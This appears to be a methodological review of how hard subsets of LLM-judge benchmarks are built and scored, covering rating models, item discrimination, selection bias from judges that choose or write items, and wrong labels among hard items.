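*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that rates judges and items together. For the benchmark, GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of long conversations about a machine-learning paper, a biomedical text or a company's financial filing. One conversation in each pair has a single flaw in one of the assistant's turns, while in the other the assistant handles a similar situation well. There are seven kinds of flaw, such as contradicting an earlier statement or inventing an answer that the source doesn't contain.

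A judge earns credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the flawed turn and names the kind of flaw. Guessing all three correctly is very unlikely, so the benchmark largely avoids the 50% floor that comes from guessing between two conversations.

Tang and colleagues treat each verdict as a match between a judge and an item. The judge wins if it is right, and the item wins if the judge is wrong. They rate both sides with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking players from the results of their matches:

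Pr(judge j is right on item q) = θj / (θj + θq)

Here θ is a positive strength, and an item's strength is its difficulty. The formula can be written as σ(log θj − log θq), which is the two-parameter model with every item's discrimination set to 1. Tang and colleagues convert the strengths to Elo ratings, the chess scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

They dropped 118 of the 821 pairs that passed automatic checks because the 21 judges were either all right or all wrong on them, so these pairs couldn't affect the comparison. The judges were unanimous on a third of the pairs with an invented answer, but on none of the pairs with a badly organised answer. They also removed 17 pairs with labelling problems and the hardest 5% of the rest, where a human check had found the most unreliable labels. This left 652 pairs.

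The ratings give the probability that a given judge will reach the right verdict on a given item. The median rating is 849 for pairs in which the assistant refuses an answerable question, and 1525 for pairs in which it should have asked the user to clarify an ambiguous one.

| Judge | Rating | Chance on a pair rated 849 | Chance on a pair rated 1525 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 99.8% | 92.4% |
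| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1505 | 97.8% | 47.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 37.7% | 1.2% |

Gemini and Haiku differ by 45 points on the harder pair but only two on the easier one. The easier pair better distinguishes Haiku from gpt-oss-20b, with a gap of 60 points instead of 46. A hard subset is therefore most useful for comparing strong judges.

### What the rating model adds to accuracy

When every judge evaluates every item, Bradley–Terry ratings rank the judges in the same order as accuracy does. Fitting sets each judge's rating so that the predicted number of right verdicts equals the actual number, so on the same items, a judge with more right verdicts gets a higher rating, whichever items it got right. The full two-parameter model can produce a different order because it weights each right verdict by the item's discrimination.

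The ratings are still useful when the data are incomplete. If one judge sees mostly easy items and another mostly hard ones, their accuracies aren't comparable, but their ratings can be, provided enough judges see items from both groups. Tang and colleagues refitted the ratings on a random 10% of the verdicts, and the rank correlation with the full results was above 0.95. This shows that a much smaller and cheaper test can produce nearly the same ranking. It is a weak test of the correction for difficulty, though, because random samples give every judge a similar mix of items.

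Ratings on the common scale are more precise for judges near the middle than for those at the top. The 95% margin of error is 37 points for mid-scale judges such as GPT-5.4 mini and 80 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the top judge. An item is most informative when the judge has a 50% chance of getting it right, but Gemini gets most items right, so few are near that point. Its lead over second-placed GPT-5.5 is 92 points, which is less than the combined margin of error of about 103 if the two ratings are independent. Separating the best judges more clearly would require more items near their level.

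The model has no separate number for discrimination, so its ratings don't show whether a hard item separates better judges from worse ones. Suppose the ten best of the 21 judges get one item right, and a random ten get another right. The model gives both items the same rating.

### Discrimination measured on RM-Bench

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) estimated discrimination from the verdicts of a much larger panel of 114 models, including six reward models, released between 2023 and 2026. The models judged 20,986 items from four judge benchmarks (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench) and three sets of multiple-choice questions. Although Land and Bikel had excluded models whose results were too similar to another's, all the generative models gave the same answer on 1,685 items (8%), and that answer was mostly the right one.

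They mainly wanted to find wrong labels, but they also fitted one discrimination value for each part of a benchmark. RM-Bench is especially useful here because its three parts share the same questions and differ only in style.

The fit used only items that models were more likely to get right if they scored better on the rest of that part. The table shows the fitted discrimination and the share of items that met this condition, calculated from the published counts.

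| Subject | Discrimination: Easy | Normal | Hard | Items following the order: Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 6.6 | 8.8 | 15.0 | 72% | 74% | 78% |
| Mathematics | 7.0 | 10.4 | 14.2 | 77% | 88% | 93% |
| Chat | 5.2 | 9.9 | 8.3 | 40% | 63% | 58% |
| Safety | 4.9 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 27% | 45% | 61% |

Suppose two judges' abilities differ by 0.4 standard deviations and an item's difficulty is halfway between them. With a 50% guessing floor, the stronger judge's chance of judging the item correctly is 23 percentage points higher than the weaker judge's if the item's discrimination is 5, 38 points higher if it is 10 and 45 points higher if it is 15.

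The Hard subset discriminates better than the Easy subset in all four subjects, and discrimination roughly doubles in code and mathematics. An item's peak information depends on the square of its discrimination, so it is about five times as high on Hard for code and four times as high for mathematics. But each Hard item is informative over a narrower range of abilities, so total information across all abilities only roughly doubles.

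The Hard subsets also have fewer items on which all the models give the same verdict, and such items don't help compare the models. Before fitting, Land and Bikel dropped 22% of the chat items in Easy and 3% of those in Hard, nearly always because the models were unanimous. In safety, they dropped 34% in Easy and 14% in Hard.

Discrimination falls slightly from Normal to Hard in chat and safety. Wrong labels are an obvious possible cause in chat, where the error detector flagged 32% of the Hard items in the analysis. They probably explain why fewer Hard items than Normal items follow the order of ability. They are less likely to explain the lower discrimination value, because the fit excluded nearly all the flagged items.

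Style may be part of the reason, since a Hard score also reflects how well a judge resists being swayed by style. If that resistance is only loosely related to general ability, it will make the ranking of judges by ability less clear. Styles differ much more in chat than in code, where Hard discriminates best.

The discrimination values are approximate. Land and Bikel capped them at 15, so the true value for Code Hard may be higher. They don't give margins of error, and the difference between 8.0 and 7.4 in safety may be chance. Fitting only selected items also makes every subset look more discriminating than it is as a whole, especially Safety Easy, where the fit included only 27% of the items.

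Elsewhere in the same study, harder material discriminates only slightly better than easier material, or no better. RewardBench's original Chat and Chat Hard sections have discrimination values of 6.6 and 7.4. Multiple-choice versions of competition mathematics problems, graded from level 1 to level 5, have values of 7.6, 9.2, 3.9, 8.8 and 7.4, with no upward trend. The mathematics problems test how well models answer questions, not how well they judge, but they show that a benchmark can become harder without separating models more sharply.

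### When harder tasks do not separate judges better

Making a task harder can reduce the differences between judges. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests how well judges evaluate plans for using software tools. Given a user's request and a list of tools, a model has to choose the right tools, supply the right inputs and call the tools in the right order. The benchmark has 3,808 tasks, each in an easy, a medium and a hard version. The harder versions word the request more vaguely, but the correct plan stays the same.

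Five models wrote plans, and six judges scored each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on four criteria. Verma and colleagues compared these scores with scores from fixed rules that check each plan against the correct one. A judge's alignment is 100% minus the average difference between its scores and the rule-based scores. Each judge scored the plans twice, with and without the correct plan as a reference.

The table shows the gap in alignment between the best and worst of the six judges, in percentage points.

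| Model that wrote the plans | No reference: easy | No reference: hard | With reference: easy | With reference: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 2.0 | 4.3 | 8.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 | 3.1 | 8.3 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.2 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

When the judges have a reference, their results are closer together on hard tasks than on easy ones for all five models. Based on the published margins of error, the gap between the best and worst judges on plans by Llama 3.3 70B is about 35 standard errors on easy tasks and 13 on hard ones. The hard tasks still distinguish these judges, but much less clearly.

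Verma and colleagues instead emphasise their finding that, without a reference, all six judges converge on hard tasks to between 77% and 82%, whatever their size. The judges' scores on hard tasks are close together, but the paper's table does not show that difficulty caused this. The gap between judges was already small on easy tasks, and it is slightly larger on hard tasks for four of the five models. The scores also range more widely than reported, from 69.0% for plans by SmolLM3-3B to 84.6% for plans by Llama 3.3 70B.

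The gaps are probably small because judges without a reference missed many errors. The prompt told them to give full marks by default. A judge that gave every plan full marks would have an alignment equal to the plans' average score under the rules. For Llama 3.3 70B on hard tasks, that average is 84.5%. The six judges scored between 83.3% and 84.6%, about as well as a judge that never looked at the plan. For SmolLM3-3B the average is 65.5%, and the judges did somewhat better, at 69.0% to 73.3%.

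Changing the default mark to 0.5 raised the judges' average alignment on hard tasks by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest planning models, but by no more than one point for the other three, so the instruction was only part of the problem. A vague request also leaves out information a judge needs to recognise a mistake, and even a more capable judge can't fully make up for that. This kind of difficulty lowers every judge's score but doesn't separate better judges from worse ones.

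### Hard for models, hard for people

Difficulty also depends on who is judging. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared people and models on 1,600 summaries of news articles. Eight people and 17 small open models (up to 14 billion parameters) rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

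Cong and colleagues fitted an IRT model for ratings, separately for human and AI raters. It predicts each rating from the summary's overall quality, the rater's strictness and how hard it is to get a high mark on the criterion being rated. For each summary and criterion, they then calculated the average distance between the actual and predicted ratings, which they call "residual hardness". A high value means that the ratings remain erratic after the IRT model has accounted for quality and strictness. Residual hardness differs from the difficulty b in the formulas above because the ratings have no right answers.

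Across the 6,400 combinations of summary and criterion, hardness for people and hardness for models had a correlation of only 0.145. People's and models' estimates of the summaries' quality agreed better, with a correlation of 0.372. Without the non-expert raters and the smallest models, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.688, while the one for hardness stayed at 0.092.

People and models also had trouble with different criteria. Cong and colleagues called a case hard for a group if its residual hardness was above that group's median.

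| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for models |
|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

The models had more trouble checking facts against an article, while the people had more trouble judging whether a summary was coherent. Cong and colleagues suggest that checking facts requires careful verification, whereas people may judge coherence by more varied standards.

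The low correlation probably exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a handful of ratings gives only a rough estimate of how hard each case is, and noise in two measurements weakens the correlation between them. The study also covers a single dataset, and larger models might find different cases hard. But its result fits the modest correlation Kohli found between models' and people's disagreements, and it fits LLMBar's Adversarial pairs, which were much harder for AI judges than for people.

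A benchmark builder who keeps only the items that people find hard may miss many that are hard for AI judges. In the summary study, 1,494 of the 6,400 cases (23%) were easy for people and hard for models. Cong and colleagues tried to predict these cases from simple features such as length and the number of digits. Given one of these cases and one other case, their classifier ranked the easy-for-people, hard-for-models case higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Surface features alone are a weak substitute for running judges on the items.

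## When the hard subset is chosen with the judges it ranks

A selecting judge is one whose verdicts helped decide which items enter a subset. Benchmark builders who use selecting judges to find hard items often rank the same judges on those items. The comparison is then circular. Items enter the subset because the selecting judges erred or disagreed on them, so those judges tend to look weaker there than they are.

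Suppose five equally good judges answer a benchmark of 1,000 yes-or-no items. All five always get the same 500 right, and each has an independent 80% chance of being right on each of the other 500, so each judge's accuracy is 90%. The benchmark's builder runs four of the judges and keeps the roughly 294 items on which they disagree. The fifth judge's accuracy falls to 80% on these items because they really are harder. The four judges used for selection score only 66%, and the 14-point gap between them and the fifth judge comes entirely from the selection.

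### A limit on the selecting judges' scores

If four judges disagree on a yes-or-no item, at least one is right and at least one is wrong, so between one and three are right. In the pass used for selection, their mean accuracy on such items must lie between 25% and 75%. For any number of judges k:

1/k ≤ mean accuracy of the selecting judges ≤ (k − 1)/k

The limits hold for each item, so they also hold for any weighted average over items, including balanced accuracy. Wrong labels don't change the limits, because reversing a label only swaps the right and wrong verdicts. An individual judge can exceed the upper limit. If one of the four were right every time, the other three could average no more than 67%. If the builder instead keeps items that at least one judge got wrong, only the upper limit applies, since all the judges may be wrong.

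RubricEval's Hard subset contains criteria on which four base judges still disagreed after checking each criterion separately. At least one judge was wrong on each of these criteria, so the judges' mean accuracy on them in that pass cannot have exceeded 75%. Pan and colleagues later scored three of the four judges on Hard, along with the two arbiters that supplied the labels and several judges that had no part in building the subset.

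| Judge | Part in building Hard | Balanced accuracy on Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Selected items | 63.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Selected items | 59.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Selected items | 55.7% |
| o3 | Supplied labels | 84.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Supplied labels | 73.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | None | 72.3% |

A selection effect could explain the low scores of the three selecting judges, but Pan and colleagues did not test for one. The best evidence for it is that GPT-4.1's score fell 32.5 points between samples of the two subsets, from 95.7% on Easy to 63.2% on Hard. The scores of the four uninvolved judges that took both subsets in full fell by 13.7 to 28.4 points. Selection would widen GPT-4.1's drop by raising its Easy score and lowering its Hard score, because an item could enter Easy only if all four base judges agreed on it,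 and Hard only if they did not.

The share of the difference that comes from selection is unknown. The 75% limit does not strictly apply to the scores in the table, because they come from a fresh run. The base judge was an experimental version of DeepSeek-V3.2, which may differ from the version scored later. The judges also differ in ability, since Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 are newer than the judges used for selection. GPT-4o, which had no part in the selection, scored 56.0%, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Pan and colleagues cite both scores as evidence that Hard is difficult even for strong models. GPT-4o's score is the better evidence, because selection cannot have lowered it.

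The arbiters have an advantage instead. Every Hard label is a verdict that o3 and DeepSeek-R1 agreed on during arbitration, though neither matched every label when Pan and colleagues scored them again like any other judge. Where a label is wrong, an arbiter gets credit for repeating its mistake, and a judge that gives the right verdict loses credit. o3 leads Gemini 3 Pro by 1.8 points, or about 1.3 standard errors, so even a small advantage of this kind could explain why it came first.

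### One subset chosen by errors, another built without them

Li and colleagues dealt with the circularity by making two hard subsets of their benchmark, JudgerEva-Standard. The full benchmark has 2,092 pairs of answers on medicine, law, mathematics, science, logical fallacies and general knowledge. Each of the four kinds of planted fault appears in 523 pairs. GPT-4o rated how subtle each fault was, and the researchers had it rewrite any that scored below 4 out of 5, up to three times. Even so, most of the seven judges scored above 90% on most measures.

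Hard-Empirical contains the 245 items on which at least one of the seven judges chose the wrong answer when the right one came first. In that order, all seven were right on the other 1,847 items. Dropping those items removes the same number of right verdicts from every judge, so it cannot change their ranking in that order. It only makes each accuracy gap between them about 8.5 times as large (2,092 ÷ 245). But the subset would be unfair to the original seven in a comparison with an eighth judge, because it would count all their errors in that order and none of the eighth judge's errors on the other 1,847 items.

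Selecting items by the judges' errors also changed the mix of faults. Invented facts make up a quarter of the full benchmark but 62% of Hard-Empirical, mainly because the weaker judges often missed them. On the invented facts in this subset, GPT-4o mini scored 12.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 92.4%.

For Hard-Constructed, Li and colleagues sampled about 288 items without looking at the judges' errors. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to add a minor flaw to each right answer, and to add one or two true statements to each wrong answer without removing its planted fault. It succeeded on 139 items. Invented facts make up 28% of this subset, and the gap between GPT-4o mini and Sonnet on them is 54 points instead of 80.

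For omitted qualifications, Claude Haiku 4.5 led Sonnet by 11 points on Hard-Empirical, although Sonnet had the higher overall score. Haiku had no lead on Hard-Constructed. The standard errors below treat each item as one observation.

| Items with an omission | Number | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Haiku's lead (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 523 | 86% | 93% | 7 | 2 |
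| Hard-Empirical | 39 | 59.2% | 70.5% | 11 | 11 |
| Hard-Constructed | 30 | 36.7% | 33.3% | −3 | 12 |

Haiku leads by more than three standard errors on the full benchmark, where no selection took place, so selection alone does not explain its lead. The difference between the two hard subsets is less than one standard error. Hard-Constructed has too few omissions to show whether Haiku's advantage carries over to harder items.

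Hard-Empirical also leaves out most of the relevant errors, because Li and colleagues selected it using only one order of the answers. The published accuracies imply that Sonnet gave about 145 wrong verdicts on omissions across both orders, and only about 30 of these are in the subset. Sonnet must have given all the others when the right answer was second.

The broader finding that overall accuracy does not predict how well a judge does on omissions did hold on Hard-Constructed. The rank correlation between the two was −0.33, though seven judges are too few to establish a negative relationship. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o mini led on omissions but ranked fifth and last overall.

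The two leaders scored 56.7% and 51.7%, but guessing would score 50%, so they were not necessarily good at noticing omissions. The other five scored between 33% and 38%, so they tended to choose the answer with the omission. The true statements that Gemini added may have led them to prefer it, or may sometimes have made it the better answer.

### Regression to the mean

Some of the errors that put items into a hard subset are accidents that the judge would not repeat. If the builder runs the same judge on the selected items again, its score will therefore tend to rise, an effect called regression to the mean. In the example with five equal judges, all the errors are accidents, so on a fresh run the scores of the four selecting judges would rise from 66% to 80%, level with the fifth.

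The size of the rise depends on how often verdicts change. Suppose a builder selects all the items that a judge got wrong. Let e be the judge's error rate on the whole benchmark, and r the share of all its verdicts that switch between right and wrong on an identical rerun. If overall accuracy stays the same, half of the switches go from wrong to right. The judge's accuracy on the selected items in the second run is therefore:

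accuracy on the rerun = (r / 2) / e

It scored zero on these items in the first run, by definition.

In Yorke's identical reruns of GPT-4.1, 21.2% of outcomes changed, which gives some idea of r. If r were that high for a judge with a 20% error rate, the judge would get 53% of its original errors right on the rerun.

That is probably much too high for items with one clearly better answer. Most changes were to or from a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. With r at 2.0%, the judge would correct 5% of its errors. Yorke also chose two models of nearly equal strength, which makes close calls common, and had no reference labels to show which verdicts were right. For comparison, Yorke cites *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), in which between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge.

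A rerun changed 43.4% of outcomes on close calls, where GPT-4.1 had called a tie in a separate run, but about 5% where it had expressed a strong preference. A subset selected by disagreement contains many close calls, so regression to the mean will be stronger there than the rate of changed outcomes across the whole benchmark suggests.

### Errors that persist on a fresh run

Scoring the judges on a fresh run removes the effect of chance errors but not of systematic ones. A judge that regularly misreads some type of criterion helps put such criteria into the hard subset, then misreads them again in the fresh run.

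Researchers studied this problem in language tests before AI judges were common. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues used 18 language models to filter four test sets. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representation of the questions, then removed those the classifiers usually answered correctly. They tested all 18 models on the remaining questions.

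Stronger filtering models generally left questions that were harder for every model, so filtering did select for real difficulty. But it lowered the filtering model's own results most. When Phang and colleagues tested a model on questions it had helped filter, its rank nearly always fell, often by several places, and never rose. They had trained the tested version separately from the version used for filtering, so the disadvantage carried over between training runs. Rerunning an unchanged judge is even less likely to remove it.

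The ranking of the other models also depended on which model did the filtering. Part of the reason may be a floor effect. On one test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80–90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45% on the test, where guessing would give about 33%. With scores so close together, a few questions could move a model several places.

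Phang and colleagues found a similar disadvantage in tests whose questions people had written to fool a model. In two rounds of one such test, the target model was RoBERTa-large. Most other models did no better than guessing on these questions, but RoBERTa-large did markedly worse than guessing.

However, selection does not always explain a low score for the model used to select the subset. Zeng and colleagues found that judges built on Llama 2 and Falcon also did worse than chance on the LLMBar pairs that ChatGPT judges had filtered.

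### When a ranked judge writes the items

A judge can also gain an advantage on a benchmark by writing its items. GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the conversations in RankJudge, and came second of 21 judges. Tang and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.7 write a smaller set from the same kinds of source, using the same instructions.

| Judge | Rank when GPT-5.5 wrote the items | Rank when Opus 4.7 wrote the items |
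|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 3 |

The new set had only 107 pairs that could distinguish the judges, compared with 652 in the original, so the exact ranks are uncertain. But the other 19 judges kept almost the same order (rank correlation 0.979), so chance is unlikely to explain why the two writers moved so far. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote neither set, which makes its first place more convincing.

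Writing the items does not always help a judge. GPT-4o wrote the flawed answers in JudgerEva but came sixth of the seven judges. Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed answers for 200 of the items. Sonnet's score on invented facts fell by 22 points, while the other six judges' scores fell by between 30 and 40. Sonnet may have spotted its own inventions more easily, but it was already the strongest judge on invented facts, and a strong judge may lose less when items get harder.

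The effect was reversed on JudgeBench, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse on pairs made from its own answers. The results probably differ because the errors arose differently. JudgeBench uses a model's unintended mistakes, which the same model may also fail to recognise as a judge. RankJudge instructed the writer to introduce a specific flaw, so the writer must have had some idea of what the flaw looks like.

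### Ways to reduce the problem

The simplest remedy is to choose the items with one group of judges and rank a different group. Phang and colleagues likewise advise against measuring a test set's difficulty with the models that filtered it. The two groups should preferably come from different model families, because related models may judge in similar ways. The choice of models can matter a lot on an ordinary question benchmark. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) flagged questions for review if weaker models did unexpectedly better on them than stronger ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they flagged 3.8% of the questions with only Qwen2.5 models, but 28.1% with a mix of families.

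Often, though, the selecting judges are among those that people most want to compare. When scoring each judge, a builder can then remove that judge's influence on the selection. To score Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a subset selected by disagreement, the builder drops the items on which only Sonnet disagreed with the others. The remaining items are exactly those on which the other selecting judges disagreed, so Sonnet's verdicts no longer affect which items count. For a subset selected by errors, the builder drops the items that only Sonnet got wrong. Neither method requires new runs if the builder has kept the original verdicts.

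In the example with five equal judges, this removes about 54 of the 294 disputed items and raises the selecting judge's expected score from 66% to 80%, the same as the fifth judge's. The loss of items can be larger in practice. In the citation benchmark described earlier, 44% of the disputed decisions had a single dissenter, although each judge would lose only those where it was the dissenter.

The same method works for a whole model family. To score any Claude model, the builder keeps only the items on which the selecting judges from other companies disagreed. Each family then has a slightly different set of items, so plain accuracies are no longer directly comparable across families. The builder can compare two judges on the items that remain for both, or use a rating model that adjusts for each item's difficulty, as Tang and colleagues do.

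Repeated runs help with accidental errors. The builder can select items on one run and score the judges on another, or run each judge several times before deciding whether an item is hard. Hu and colleagues collected 20 responses from each model to each question. But keeping only the items that a judge gets wrong every time fills the subset with that judge's habitual errors. These items are more reliably hard for that judge, which makes comparing it with other judges even less fair. Repeated runs therefore work best when the judge being scored also has no influence on which items are selected.

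Phang and colleagues also suggest filtering with a varied group of models, so that no single model bears the whole disadvantage. This costs more, and a judge outside the group still has an advantage over those inside it.

Building hard items without reference to any judge's errors avoids the selection effect, but the ranking can still be circular if one of the judges helped write the items. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the items in Hard-Constructed harder and was also one of the seven judges ranked on them. It came third, one point behind Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it gained no obvious advantage, but results on this subset alone can't rule one out. A builder can check for an advantage by having a second model write a parallel set, as Tang and colleagues did, or avoid the problem by using a writer that isn't ranked.

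## Wrong and ambiguous labels gather among the hardest items

A benchmark marks a judge wrong whenever its verdict differs from the reference label. If the label is wrong, a judge that gives the right verdict loses credit. Anyone who builds a hard subset from the items that good judges get "wrong" will therefore include mislabelled items too.

Suppose 30 labels in a benchmark of 1,000 two-choice items are wrong, and a judge's true accuracy is 95%. The judge makes real mistakes on about 48 of the 970 correctly labelled items. It is right on about 29 of the 30 mislabelled ones, and the benchmark counts these as mistakes too. Wrong labels account for 37% of the 77 apparent mistakes, although only 3% of all labels are wrong. In general, with a share e of wrong labels and a true accuracy p:

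share of apparent mistakes due to wrong labels = ep / (ep + (1 − e)(1 − p))

As judges become more accurate, label errors make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes. With the same labels, this share is 11% for a judge that is 80% accurate and 75% for one that is 99% accurate.

Using several judges to select hard items makes mislabelled items more likely to be included. A mislabelled item enters the Hard-Empirical subset built by Li and colleagues if any of the seven judges fails to match the wrong label. If 1% of the benchmark's 2,092 labels were wrong and all of those items entered the subset, they would make up nearly 9% of its 245 items.

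A filter based on disagreement doesn't use the labels, so a wrong label alone can't cause it to select an item. But the disputed items it selects are harder to label. In the tests behind RubricEval, about 15% of the arbitrated labels were wrong.

Benchmarks that test problem-solving have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 programming problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions. Three experts had vetted every problem before the benchmark's release. OpenAI didn't audit the problems that o3 solved reliably, so their flaw rate is unknown.

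Humanity's Last Exam is another example, because its organisers tested candidate questions on leading models and favoured those the models failed. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions read closely had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer.

### What random label errors do to scores

Suppose a share e of the labels on two-choice items is flipped at random. A judge with true accuracy p earns credit in two ways. It can be right on a correctly labelled item, with probability (1 − e)p, or wrong on a mislabelled one, with probability e(1 − p). Adding these gives:

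observed accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

If 15% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 85% and a judge that guesses scores 50%. Gaps between judges are multiplied by 1 − 2e, where e is the share of wrong labels. Here that factor is 0.7, so a true gap of 20 points appears as 14.

The smaller gap is also harder to detect. If two judges have true accuracies of 90% and 70% and their scores are independent, the gap on 200 items is about 5.2 standard errors. With 15% of the labels wrong, the judges score 78% and 64%, and the gap is 3.1 standard errors. The builder would need about 2.7 times as many items to offset the wrong labels.

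By the same formula, if about 15% of the labels in RubricEval's Hard subset are wrong at random, Gemini 3 Pro's 83.0% is close to the highest score a judge could be expected to get. A better judge could then score only slightly higher.

Random label errors make the ranking of the judges harder to detect, but they don't change the expected ranking as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

### When the errors are not random

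Errors that follow a pattern can reverse the order. Let p now be a judge's accuracy on correctly labelled items, and let m be the share of mislabelled items on which it agrees with the wrong label:

observed accuracy = (1 − e)p + em

Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong. Judge A matches 90% of the correct labels and 10% of the wrong ones, so it scores 66%. Judge B matches 80% of the correct labels and 60% of the wrong ones, so it scores 74%. B scores eight points higher, even though A does ten points better on the correctly labeled items.

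Land and Bikel found that one judge, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, had an unusually high m. It belongs to the series with the highest RM-Bench scores reported earlier. On preference benchmarks, it agreed with 78% of the labels that their method identified as probably wrong, compared with 38% for other reward models. In a subset where 30% of the labels are wrong, that difference would add 12 points to its score.

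The model may have seen benchmark items in its training data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. The model may also rely on the same rule of thumb as the labels. Land and Bikel could not check for overlap because the training data are not public. OpenAI found clearer signs of prior exposure in its coding benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew on the software's release notes, which described the required change.

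### Finding wrong labels from the pattern of verdicts

When an item has a clear, correct label, strong judges should match it more often than weak ones do. If they match it less often, the label is suspect.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, give this idea a mathematical basis. They assume that a model's total score captures everything the benchmark reveals about its ability, which implies that the chance of a right answer rises with ability on every item. Total score also rises with ability, so under this assumption it can't be negatively correlated with success on any item across models. A negative correlation therefore suggests a faulty item. When the researchers used such signals to choose questions for expert review on nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws.

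Most benchmarks cannot satisfy this assumption. If an item depends on a skill that the strongest models lack, the correlation can be negative even though the label is right. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) notes that an item can also fit badly with the rest of a test because it depends on irrelevant knowledge or quirks of format.

Land and Bikel developed a more elaborate detector for their panel of 114 models. It adds an upper limit to the item response model described earlier:

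P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

P is the chance that a model matches the label, θ is the model's ability, and a and b are the item's discrimination and difficulty. The lower limit c is the chance for a very weak model, and the upper limit d is the chance for an extremely strong one. On a difficult but correctly labelled item, d should still be close to 1. On a mislabelled item, it should be close to 0. The detector works in four steps:

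1. Land and Bikel estimate each model's ability from the items that broadly follow the order of ability, which keeps most wrong labels out of the estimate. They then fix the abilities.
2. For each item, they fit the curve with d set to 1, so that the chance of matching the label can only rise with ability.
3. They fit it again with d set to 0, so that the chance can only fall.
4. They compare how well the two curves explain the models' verdicts, and flag the item if the falling curve does better.

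The measure of fit is the average log-likelihood per verdict, which is higher when a curve gives the observed verdicts a higher probability. Suppose 20 models judge an item. Seven of the ten weaker models match the label, but only one of the ten stronger models does. A curve that can't fall fits best as a flat line at 40%, with a fit of −0.67. A falling curve can pass through 70% for the weaker models and 10% for the stronger ones, with a fit of −0.47. The falling curve fits better by 0.20, so the detector flags the item. The researchers can also use the size of this difference to rank flagged items by how suspicious they are.

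Direct estimates of d bunch at the two extremes, too close together to rank the items there. The fitting procedure can also settle on the wrong solution. For example, one mislabelled item received an estimated upper limit of 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious, even though the falling curve fit its verdicts better than the rising one.

### How accurate the detector is

To check the results at scale, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 read strong models' arguments for and against each label and classify the label as correct, wrong or subjective. Of the 200 most suspicious labels, 95% were wrong, leaving out the subjective items. The detector flagged 874 of the 19,164 items it analysed, and 81% of these were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. That 3% is roughly 550 items, so on these figures the detector found a little over half of the mislabelled or subjective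 items.

GPT-5.4's check of the labels is not fully independent, because GPT-5.4 is a strong model and the detector looks for items on which strong models reject the label. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items, but other strong models may share its biases. The researchers also read the most suspicious items themselves. They confirmed many errors but found that GPT-5.4 sometimes judged a label correct when "subjective" would have been more accurate.

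The detector can also flag a sound item. It flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which two independent experts had to agree with the answer. On the flagged questions, weak models seemed to guess while strong models converged on a plausible wrong answer. A wrong label can produce the same pattern of verdicts, so Land and Bikel treat a flag as a reason for someone to review the item.

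Flags are less reliable when the panel of judges is small. Among the 100 most suspicious items, precision fell from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven.

### Errors depend on how the items were built

The table shows the share of RM-Bench items that the detector flagged. In Easy comparisons the right answer has the richer style, and in Hard ones the wrong answer does.

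| RM-Bench subject | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 15% | 13% | 32% |
| Code | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| Safety | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Mathematics | 2% | 1% | 3% |

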